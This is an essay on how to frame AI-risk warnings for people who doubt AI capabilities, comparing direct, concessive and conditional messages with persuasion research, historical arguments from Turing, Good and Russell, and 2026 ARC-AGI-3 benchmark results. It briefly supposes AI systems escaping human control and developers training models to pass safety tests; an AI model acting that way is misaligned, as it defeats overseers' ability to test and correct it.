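# Conditional and Concessive Arguments about AI Risk for People Who Doubt AI Capabilities

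## Capability skeptics and the ways of addressing them

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from biased decisions and lost jobs to catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over powerful machines. The case for worrying about catastrophe rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems will become able to do most of what skilled people can do, or more. The second is that such systems could cause enormous harm, either because someone misuses them or because they pursue goals their makers never intended. Many people doubt the first claim because they think AI is weak, overhyped or close to its limits, so they never discuss the second.

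A capability skeptic is someone who doubts that AI is, or will soon be, powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, is now one of the best-known scientists warning about it. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) replies to more than a dozen groups of people who see no cause for alarm. Three of these groups doubt capability: people who think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away, people who expect it only after many decades, and people who think AI may equal humans but never far exceed them. Most of the other groups are willing to discuss powerful AI, but expect it to be kind, trust companies and existing laws to keep it safe, or think regulation is hopeless.

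It is hard to say how common capability skepticism is among the public. Some campaigners who talk to students and passers-by report that the objection they hear most is "AI won't be very powerful." These reports are anecdotal and cover only people willing to stop and talk.

### Four doubts about capability

Someone who says AI is overhyped may mean any of four doubts, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

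Some skeptics think that AI is weak now. They usually point to a chatbot's confident blunder, or to the observation that language models only predict the next word. Bengio grants that such systems do not think as humans do, but replies that the risk depends on how much a system can achieve, whatever goes on inside it. A conditional argument, of the form "if AI reached this ability, that would follow", addresses this doubt well because it does not require present systems to be capable. Anyone can also check the doubt against the newest systems. It becomes outdated quickly, and a judgement based on the chatbots of two years ago may no longer hold.

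Another skeptic may accept that AI has improved fast but expect progress to stall. History gives this some support. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, describes two AI bubbles. The first burst in the late 1960s, when early work on machine learning and machine translation disappointed, and the second followed the commercial excitement over "expert systems" in the 1980s. Ada Lovelace, writing in 1843 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, warned that people tend first to overrate a new subject and then to undervalue it. About a century passed before engineers finished a general-purpose electronic machine. These precedents don't show that another stall is due. But a conditional argument gives this skeptic no reason to change her forecast, because she can accept everything that follows "if capabilities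 keep improving" and still expect them not to. To persuade her, a speaker needs evidence about the trend, or a separate argument that even a modest chance of continued progress justifies precautions.

A third doubt is that present techniques can never produce general ability, however much money and data companies put into them. Someone can hold this view and still worry about catastrophe. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, called it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough, and described the language systems of the time as brittle and often parrot-like. He wrote that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that nobody could predict when they would come. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who in 1977 asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and guessed that success would take between five and 500 years.

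The wording of the "if" matters a lot to a skeptic who thinks language models are a dead end. "If capabilities keep improving" suggests further progress with the methods she doubts. "If anyone builds a system that can do the work of a skilled researcher" leaves the method open, so she can consider it without changing her view of language models. A few people go further and hold that no machine could have general ability. The conditional has no force for them until a speaker has argued that such a machine is possible. Russell does this by asking what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His question is a fair answer to the claim that such machines will never exist, but it is weak against the claim that they are centuries away, since many things that physics allows remain very far off.

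Finally, someone may think that claims about AI's abilities are marketing. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports that critics from the field of AI ethics often make the related complaint that arguments about human extinction overhype the systems and draw attention away from the harm they already do. A conditional argument does not answer this doubt, because the doubt is about the speakers' motives. A listener who takes talk of dangerous superintelligence for advertising can take "if AI becomes dangerously intelligent" for subtler advertising, so the charge needs its own discussion. Even if the marketing motive is real, it does not settle what AI can do, because a company can exaggerate a powerful product. The same suspicion can apply to opponents of regulation, who, Bengio observes, often have a financial or personal interest in faster development.

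People often hold more than one of these doubts. Someone who says "It's just autocomplete, and they are pumping the share price" believes both that AI is weak now and that its makers have a financial motive to exaggerate. Answering only the part about autocomplete may well not persuade them.

### Direct, concessive and conditional framing

Speakers can frame warnings about AI risk to capability skeptics in three main ways. A speaker using direct framing states that dangerous AI is likely or near, and that the risk is high. A speaker using concessive framing acknowledges a limit of present AI, then argues that the risk still matters. A speaker using conditional framing argues what would follow if AI reached some capability, without asserting that it will. The "if" part of a conditional statement is called the antecedent, and the "then" part is called the consequent.

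The three messages below are invented illustrations, with no campaign or experiment behind them. They end with the same request.

| Framing | Sample message |
|---|---|
| Direct | AI systems that can do most skilled work without supervision are likely within a few years, and the risk that people will lose control of them is high. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems. |
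| Concessive | Today's AI systems make careless mistakes and need people to keep them on track in long projects. Even so, the risk that people will lose control of later systems is high. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems. |
| Conditional | If AI systems become able to do most skilled work without supervision, the risk that people will lose control of them will be high. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems. |

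In the direct message, the speaker makes a forecast, and a listener who rejects it has little reason to continue. In the concessive message, the speaker gives no date but still asserts a high risk, and the listener has to work out how such clumsy systems become dangerous. In the conditional message, the speaker asserts only a link between an ability and a danger. But the last sentence of that message also assumes that the ability has a real chance of arriving, because otherwise nobody would bother to test for it.

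Real texts usually mix these forms. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, comes close to the direct form. It answers the skeptic who thinks AI is far off by saying that continued progress makes powerful systems "inevitable at some point", and it concludes that skeptical arguments generally rest on flawed reasoning. The skeptic therefore has to give up the disputed belief before the conversation can continue. But the same reply also argues that safety research needs ample time even if such systems are distant, a point a skeptic could accept.

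A speaker may also combine the forms by admitting that AI makes careless mistakes and then making a conditional argument. Skeptics can use the same forms. They can say outright that AI is a bubble, grant that it writes good software but deny that this leads to anything general, or argue that if progress stalls, today's precautions will have been a great waste. Any test a listener applies to a conditional warning applies equally to a conditional reassurance.

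### Early uses of the conditional form

The conditional argument is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect them to take control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traces the next step to 1959, when the British statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described a mechanism by which machines could improve rapidly.

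Good gave the idea its best-known form in a later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not assume that anyone will ever build the first machine. Even if someone did, the explosion might not follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow does not account for this possibility.

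Good also made a separate forecast. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on the site organism.earth. That forecast failed, but its failure did not affect his conditional claim. Conditional claims are attractive because a missed date doesn't refute them, but they also call for caution because they gain no support as time passes.

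The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat quotes the reply Good gave six decades ago, which combines a concession with a conditional. Good granted that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but added that if engineers could build one, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

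Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not mainly writing to warn people. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat notes that later writers tend to drop this proviso. In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. He still thought the machine would lead to an explosion, but he now expected a bad outcome instead of a good one. A listener can therefore accept that an explosion would follow without accepting that it would be a disaster.

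Russell turned the conditional into a question for his own profession. The last section of his textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" and reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought it possibly the most important question facing humanity. That year he put it to a conference of AI researchers in *The Future of AI*, a set of slides that quoted Good's sentence about the last invention without the proviso. The question suits AI researchers unusually well because success is their stated goal, so they can hardly dismiss it as absurd. The general public has no such commitment and may answer that the researchers will not succeed.

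The question also did not rest on a claim that success was close. Russell opens *Human Compatible* by admitting that nobody can predict how or when the technology will develop, and asks readers to plan for the possibility of machines that far exceed human decision-making. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his estimate of about eighty years, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Still, he rarely leaves it entirely open whether AI will succeed. The 2013 slides state that progress is accelerating and that researchers may soon have a roadmap, and the 2022 essay, after denying that general-purpose AI is near, calls the momentum behind it apparently unstoppable. In his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell told a sympathetic audience that people might disagree about timelines but that almost nobody thought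 such AI impossible.

Less than two weeks earlier, Bengio had published replies to people who think human-level AI is impossible or remote. He tells the first group that consciousness and "true" intelligence are beside the point, that AI's abilities have risen for decades, and that there is no scientific reason to think human intelligence is the maximum possible. He concludes only that nobody can rule out human-level AI. He concedes to those who expect it to take many decades that the dialogue systems of 2024 did not reason and plan as well as humans, and that new breakthroughs might be necessary. But he points out that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already planned better than people within Go, so combining such planning with a language model's knowledge might be the missing step. Legislation and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so he sees uncertainty about the date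 as a reason to start on them now. He objects above all to people who talk as though AI will stay at its current level forever.

In these replies, Bengio goes well beyond a conditional argument. He asks what would happen if someone built a superintelligent AI with dangerous goals, but he also says that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk should first have very strong evidence. A skeptic may think the burden of proof falls instead on whoever predicts an unprecedented machine. Critics have compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake justifies acting on any probability, however tiny. Bengio answers with a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. Researchers' guesses are weak evidence, as he partly admits, but he is right to respond with a probability estimate, because the objection is about probability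 and a conditional argument doesn't provide one.

### What a speaker may want to achieve

Experiments on messages about AI risk do not all measure the same kind of persuasion. A speaker may want the listener to accept the conditional claim that AI would be dangerous if it had a certain ability, or to think that ability more likely to arrive. Suppose a skeptic and a campaigner both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if AI becomes able to do most skilled work unsupervised, but the skeptic gives that ability a 2 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and the campaigner gives it 80 percent. They agree about the conditional, but the risk by this route is 0.2 percent for the skeptic and 8 percent for the campaigner. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly treats the danger as a product of uncertain probabilities and suggests averaging it over a range of values, for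 instance from a poll of experts.

Accepting an argument is also different from acting on it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalls that he had read books on AI safety and knew some of the arguments before he took them seriously. By his account, the arguments alone did not persuade him. He changed his mind after he saw from ChatGPT that progress was faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and after he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, which stirred strong feelings in him.

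Many campaigners care most about support for precautions, such as the safety tests in the sample message. Support can rise without people changing their beliefs about future AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want independent testing because of fraud or discrimination today, and Bengio argues that people worried about present harms and those worried about later ones should unite behind public oversight for this reason. An experiment that finds more support for regulation after a conditional message therefore does not show that people who read the message now expect powerful AI.

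The remaining outcome is trust in the speaker. A listener may think the speaker was fair and worth hearing again even after rejecting the whole message, or may feel manipulated despite agreeing with it. Trust matters most when the conversation has to continue for years, and an experimenter who asks about policy right after a single message can miss it entirely.

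## Granting what AI cannot yet do

The sample concessive message opens by admitting that today's AI systems are careless and need supervision. A speaker who volunteers a fact that hurts her own case tends to look more honest than one who hides it. She also raises the obvious objection before the listener does, so the listener need not spend the rest of the message waiting to say that chatbots get things wrong. Once they agree about present systems, they can discuss their real disagreement, which is about later ones.

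But a concession also hands the listener a reason to reject the conclusion, so much depends on what the speaker does next.

### Leaving a concession standing, or answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it omits opposing points and two-sided if it mentions them. A two-sided message is refutational if it argues against those points and nonrefutational if it does not.

The sample message is closer to the nonrefutational kind. After the admission, the words "Even so" lead straight to the claim that the risk from later systems is high. The speaker gives no reason why the clumsiness of present systems fails to settle the matter. A refutational version, also invented, could read:

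> Today's AI systems make careless mistakes and need people to keep them on track in long projects. Developers are working to remove both faults, because customers will pay for systems that need less supervision. But a system that works unchecked for weeks could do damage all that time before anyone notices. Governments should require independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems.

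In the new sentences, the speaker still admits that AI makes mistakes and disputes only the inference that it will therefore not become dangerous. If a skeptic replies that developers may try and fail, the speaker needs evidence that they are succeeding. But the skeptic now has a specific claim to examine, whereas the first version only contrasted clumsy systems with high risk.

Speakers often refute an objection by arguing that it is false. In a concession, they accept the listener's factual claim but deny that it supports the conclusion. Research usually does not separate these two kinds of answer, so its findings may apply less well to concessions than to ordinary rebuttals.

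### Experiments on two-sided messages

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played US soldiers a recorded talk arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. It was early 1945, and the Army worried that its soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany. One version of the talk gave only reasons to expect a long war, and the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one, such as Japan's weaknesses. On average the two versions changed opinions about equally. But the two-sided version worked better on men who had expected a short war and on high-school graduates, while the one-sided version worked better on men who already expected a long war and on those with less schooling.

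Japan surrendered about three months after Germany, so both versions had persuaded soldiers of a forecast that was badly wrong. The fact that a message persuades people is not evidence that it is true, whether it warns them about AI or reassures them.

If the wartime pattern held generally, concessions would work especially well on capability skeptics, because they start out opposed to the conclusion. Later research gives little support to this idea and suggests that answering the opposing point matters more.

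An experiment with a single message cannot show whether listeners responded to its form or to its particular wording. Allen and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, tried 17 messages and found the same order across them: refutational messages persuaded best, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Allen (1991) found the same order in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, which combined the results of many experiments. He concluded that the results fitted the discounting hypothesis, which holds that listeners give less weight to a speaker who seems to hide the other side. He also concluded that they contradicted a rival prediction, drawn from a theory of how closely people think about messages, that the better form would depend on whether the audience already favored the speaker's view.

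The fit is incomplete, though. If listeners simply rewarded candor, an unanswered concession should also beat silence, and it did worse.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, examined credibility as well as persuasiveness in a larger review in 1999, and separated consumer advertising from other topics. The table shows how each kind of two-sided message compared with a one-sided message.

| Kind of message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
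|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational, not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
| Refutational, advertising | No significant difference, few studies | No significant difference, few studies |
| Nonrefutational, advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

Warnings about AI risk are a nonadvertising topic, and on such topics the review found that speakers did not become more credible by admitting a weakness without answering it. Advertisers did, perhaps because nobody expects them to mention a product's faults. A skeptic who regards talk of dangerous AI as marketing might react as people do to advertisements, finding the speaker more credible for an unanswered admission but not changing his mind. This is a guess, since no study in the review could have tested it.

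O'Keefe also found that the audience's starting position and education made no substantial difference, so a speaker has no good reason to save concessions for hostile or well-educated listeners. But all these studies predate today's AI systems, and a dispute over a fast-changing technology may differ from the topics they used.

### How much the choice matters

The differences are small. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a conference paper in which O'Keefe summarized his earlier review, reports them as correlations. A positive correlation here means that the two-sided version persuaded better than the one-sided version, and zero means that they did equally well. The average was 0.08 across 42 studies of refutational messages and −0.05 across 65 studies of nonrefutational ones. O'Keefe explains the negative figure by saying that a speaker who raises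 an opposing argument without answering it in effect gives the audience reasons to disagree.

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) illustrate such numbers by imagining that persuasiveness is scored like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A correlation of 0.10 would then mean a difference of about 3 points. On that scale, a message that concedes an objection and answers it scores a little over 2 points higher than one that doesn't mention the objection, while a message that concedes it without answering scores about 1.5 points lower.

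The two researchers reanalyzed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humor. For sidedness, they had 107 studies with 20,111 participants, and the mean effect was *r* = −0.002. That average combines 42 studies of refutational two-sided messages with 65 of nonrefutational ones, and their gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so it doesn't show that concessions make no difference.

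O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated two ranges around the mean. The 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.035 to 0.030, is where the true average probably lies, and it is narrow because there are so many studies. The 95 percent prediction interval, from −0.277 to 0.273, is where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. On the IQ-like scale, the two-sided version could turn out worse or better than the one-sided version by as much as 8 to 9 points.

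The prediction interval matters more to someone about to give a talk. She will address one audience with one message, and she cannot tell from the average over a hundred past studies how that audience will respond. But the interval still describes a group's average response, so it cannot predict how an individual skeptic will react.

Some of the prediction interval's width comes from mixing answered and unanswered concessions, but separating cases more finely rarely makes results dependable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at the 30 choices under one specified condition at a time, such as a particular kind of message or audience, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals still included both negative and positive effects. They advise choosing the form that does better on average, but expecting a small advantage that will sometimes reverse. So a speaker who concedes a limit of AI should answer it, but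 shouldn't count on the answer to win over a particular audience.

Two other choices look somewhat more promising than answering opposing points, which had a mean *r* of 0.08. Messages that spelled out their supporting arguments did better than messages that left them implicit, with a mean *r* of 0.138 across 18 studies. Stating the conclusion openly had a mean of 0.102 across 17 studies. Neither choice is certain to help, because both prediction intervals include negative values (−0.113 to 0.372 for arguments and −0.185 to 0.373 for conclusions).

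Speakers sometimes avoid stating their conclusion or their reasons because they fear that a stated conclusion will sound pushy, or that each stated reason will give the listener another thing to attack. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe found no sign that explicit conclusions worked less well on people who began by disagreeing. He also reports that people who think hard about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments. A skeptic who follows AI closely is likely to examine the answer to a concession carefully, and a weak answer will then hurt the speaker's case more than it would with an inattentive listener.

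The sample message already includes its conclusion, a request for independent safety tests. It lacks the argument that connects careless systems today with dangerous systems later, which the refutational version supplies. More evidence for that argument would probably help further. Of the 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, only giving more evidence and one sales technique had prediction intervals that were entirely positive.

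These numbers measure the difference between two versions of a message, which can be close to zero even when both versions persuade many people. No one knows whether the gains from several good choices add up. O'Keefe and Hoeken also caution that the published averages may be too high, because studies with weak results are less likely to be published. An experimenter needs about 780 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, but the median study in their review had 161. A single small experiment that finds a large benefit from conceding a limit therefore deserves suspicion.

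### Conceding too much

A speaker who wants to seem fair may concede too much and describe AI as weaker than it is, especially if she learned about its failures some time ago. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), first titled "When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution", described this problem among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Samuel Bowman, then a researcher in the field at New York University, used "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound less capable than they are.

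One of his examples begins with a sound 2017 experiment, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered passages in a reading test to mislead AI systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two altered versions, compared with 81 on the original. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the altered versions. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current AI, often without saying which systems had failed.

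Bowman also sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, which Google had released in 2018. He accepts that careful analysis takes time, but the delay means that a reader surveying the field will find the failures of old systems reported alongside the successes of newer ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design, DeBERTa, got 96 percent right.

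Two of Bowman's other examples concern failures that mean less than they seem to. In the first, some researchers build a test only from questions that a particular model has already got wrong, so that model must score zero, however able it is, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman notes that even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because many questions about language have no single correct answer. The second is an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman thinks the argument is sound if "meaning" refers to a link between words and the world outside language. But it has no implications for how well such a system will translate or answer questions, though some authors cited it as if it did.

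These mistakes can damage the speaker's cause. Bowman imagines a company whose language system works well for its own purposes but harms other people. If researchers tell the company that the system understands nothing, it has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that the system is biased. Bowman offers this as reasoning and did not measure any loss of trust. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI risk. A programmer who uses a capable AI system every day will notice if a campaigner concedes that AI cannot write working software, and she may then doubt his warnings.

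A skeptic who does not use AI may instead accept the outdated concession and become more confident that there is nothing to worry about.

Bowman also criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, such as a well-known 2018 paper's claim that machine translation had reached human parity. He thinks better testing would make people less likely to overstate or understate what AI can do. A campaigner who understates AI's limits to make the danger feel close deserves the same criticism.

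### How quickly a concession can expire

An accurate concession can become false within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. The games have no instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1 percent at the launch in March 2026. The first reports put the best score at 0.37 percent, and ARC Prize's revised paper in April put it at 0.50 percent.

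A speaker looking for something to concede could hardly have asked for a clearer result. The table shows what happened to it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's official test, as revised in April |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official test |
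| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the test, up from the 0.43 percent that OpenAI's previous model had scored three months earlier. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the new score scandalously low by human standards and scandalously high compared with other models, and said that AI would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Within weeks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a score almost four times as high.

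ARC Prize scores efficiency on each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player took by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1 percent for that level, even though it finished. It was therefore fair to concede in March that AI scored below 1 percent, but saying that AI could solve fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles would have misdescribed the score.

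Test conditions also greatly affect scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, which is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

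François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable but that software designed for this test was not. He conceded that different settings make companies harder to compare.

Both September scores belong to the same model on the same day. Greg Kamradt, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even on the Standard harness, the score ranged from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is the appropriate comparison over time, because comparing 0.50 with 99.9 percent would mix the effect of better models with that of a more permissive test setup.

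A skeptic can still question how much general ability the higher scores reflect. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI can now learn any new game the way people do. But the March concession is still out of date, because it was about scores on ARC-AGI-3.

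### Wording a concession so that it stays true

The claim "AI can't solve simple puzzles that people find easy" is hard to check because it doesn't include a date, system or test. It also sounds like a claim about all AI, including systems nobody has built. "In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3" is much better, because later progress cannot make it false.

A date alone is not enough. A speaker who used that sentence in October without mentioning the September results would be saying something true but leaving the listener with a false idea of current AI, which is the mistake Bowman found in his colleagues' citations. So the speaker has to look for a newer result shortly before speaking, preferably from whoever runs the test, and report it with its conditions. She might say, "On September 3, 2026, the best model scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's Standard harness,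 and 99.9 percent on one that preserved its reasoning between requests." Those scores leave little to concede, so an honest speaker would choose another limit.

A speaker who knows only that a system failed a test should say that it "has not" done the task, because saying that it "cannot" is a prediction about every later attempt. She should also say how often the system fails, if anyone has measured it, since "makes mistakes" is true both of a system that errs once in three attempts and of one that errs once in a thousand. The sample message doesn't say how often careless mistakes happen, and its remark about them will probably stay true for a long time partly because it is so vague.

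The argument that follows a concession should still hold if AI overcomes the conceded limit. A new test score can refute a speaker who argues that the risk is still some way off because AI fails a certain test. If she argues instead that AI should be tested before release because nobody knows how soon its remaining limits will disappear, a new score only makes her example out of date. Bengio's case for starting early on legislation works this way, because it does not depend on what he conceded about the dialogue systems of 2024. Anyone who repeats that concession today should first check it against current systems.

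Skeptics should date their evidence too. Someone who cited the March scores to show that AI was far from handling new situations had a reasonable argument at the time. Anyone repeating it after September would need to explain why the newer scores do not count, for instance by pointing to results on private tests such as Witness.

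## What "if capabilities keep improving" does and does not assert

A speaker who concedes something about today's AI has to keep checking that it is still true. She can avoid most of that work by using a conditional, such as "if capabilities keep improving, people could lose control of AI", which doesn't require her to describe present systems in any detail. But she usually also wants the listener to support some precaution now, and a listener can accept the conditional without doing so.

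### From the conditional to a decision

To get from "if AI gains this capability, this harm is likely" to "act now", a listener has to believe that AI might gain the capability and that the harm might follow. She also has to believe that some action would make the harm less likely and is worth taking despite its downsides. Finally, she needs a reason not to wait until the capability looks closer, such as the years it takes to pass laws.

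The two probabilities set a minimum for the risk:

P(H) ≥ P(A) × P(H given A)

The right-hand side is the risk that comes through A. The total may be higher, because H could also happen without A.

Dana and Victor are two invented listeners. Both think that if AI systems become able to do most skilled work without supervision within twenty years (A), there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI (H). That is too low to call H "likely", but high enough for them to accept the sample conditional message, which is only that the risk would be high. Dana gives A a 5 percent chance and Victor gives it 0.01 percent. They also agree that safety tests would remove a tenth of the risk, and that H would cause $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

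| | Dana | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 5% | 0.01% |
| Probability of H given A | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of H through A | 1% (1 in 100) | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |
| Risk that tests would remove | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Most that the tests are worth | $100 billion | $200 million |

If the tests cost $1 billion, Dana should support them and Victor should not, although they agree completely about the conditional.

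Dana can still decline at a later step. At a cost of $1 billion, the tests must remove at least a thousandth of the risk to be worth it to her. She may doubt they would remove even that much if she thinks developers will train their systems to pass or that the dangerous system will come from a country without tests. She may also count costs outside the budget. If testing delayed medicines and other products worth more than $100 billion, she would refuse even tests that worked as promised.

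Victor's refusal depends heavily on the price. He would support a $50 million program to monitor AI progress if it removed as much risk as the tests, so a speaker may be more likely to win his support by asking for less money than by arguing harder. She could also raise the estimate of the damage. But if she counts every future generation, the estimate becomes so large that even 0.01 percent justifies almost any expense, and Victor can fairly object that this is Pascal's wager again.

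Victor's total risk may also be far above 0.002 percent. Suppose he gives the same catastrophe a 0.5 percent chance if A never happens, because he expects armies to give unreliable software control of weapons. His total is then about 0.502 percent, and nearly all of it comes from weak AI controlling weapons. A speaker who learns this should drop "if capabilities keep improving" and discuss that risk instead.

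Someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will be harmless disagrees with both of them about the 20 percent, and needs a different argument.

### What "keep improving" can mean

Dana and Victor could put numbers on A because it was fairly definite. "Capabilities keep improving" is vaguer, since it might mean that AI systems get higher test scores, do their present work more reliably, or gain general autonomy, which is the ability to carry out long projects in many fields without anyone choosing the steps.

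Test scores, reliability and the range of tasks a system can do may improve separately. A score can jump because someone changed the test settings and not the model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Reliability can also improve greatly while a score barely moves. Suppose a project has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish about 90 percent. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one point. Greater reliability also doesn't have to widen the range of tasks, since a translation program could stop making mistakes and still be unable to do anything but translate.

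The harm in the "then" part may follow from only one of these improvements. More reliable systems would probably cause fewer accidents, though they would also be more useful to criminals. Loss of control is mainly a worry with generally autonomous systems, because people have many chances to stop a system that waits for instructions at every step.

A speaker who blurs the meanings of "capabilities keep improving" can inflate the risk without saying anything false. Suppose Dana is 95 percent sure that test scores will keep rising. The speaker gets her to agree that capabilities will very probably keep improving, then describes people losing control of autonomous machines, which Dana says sounds about 20 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives 19 percent. But Dana gave the 20 percent assuming general autonomy, which she thinks is only 5 percent likely, so she puts the risk by this route at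 1 percent.

Rising test scores are some evidence that autonomy is coming, and a skeptic who denies this should explain why. Skeptics who say "AI has stopped improving" should also say what they mean, because scores on any test flatten as they approach 100 percent, even if the systems are still getting better at other tasks.

The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann found a similar confusion in forecasts about brain implants. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes the draft minutes of a workshop, which reported that completely paralyzed patients could spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, by the time of the workshop. The minutes said that if progress continued similarly, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from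 operating a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts as speech does. Scientists had not established that thoughts were objects in the brain that a machine could pick up, so faster spelling was not evidence of progress toward transmitting them.

### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

*If and Then* is mainly about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and the hope of using it to greatly increase people's physical and mental powers. Ethicists were already debating who should have a right to such enhancements, though nobody could make them. Nordmann criticizes both supporters and opponents for arguing as though the technology were on its way.

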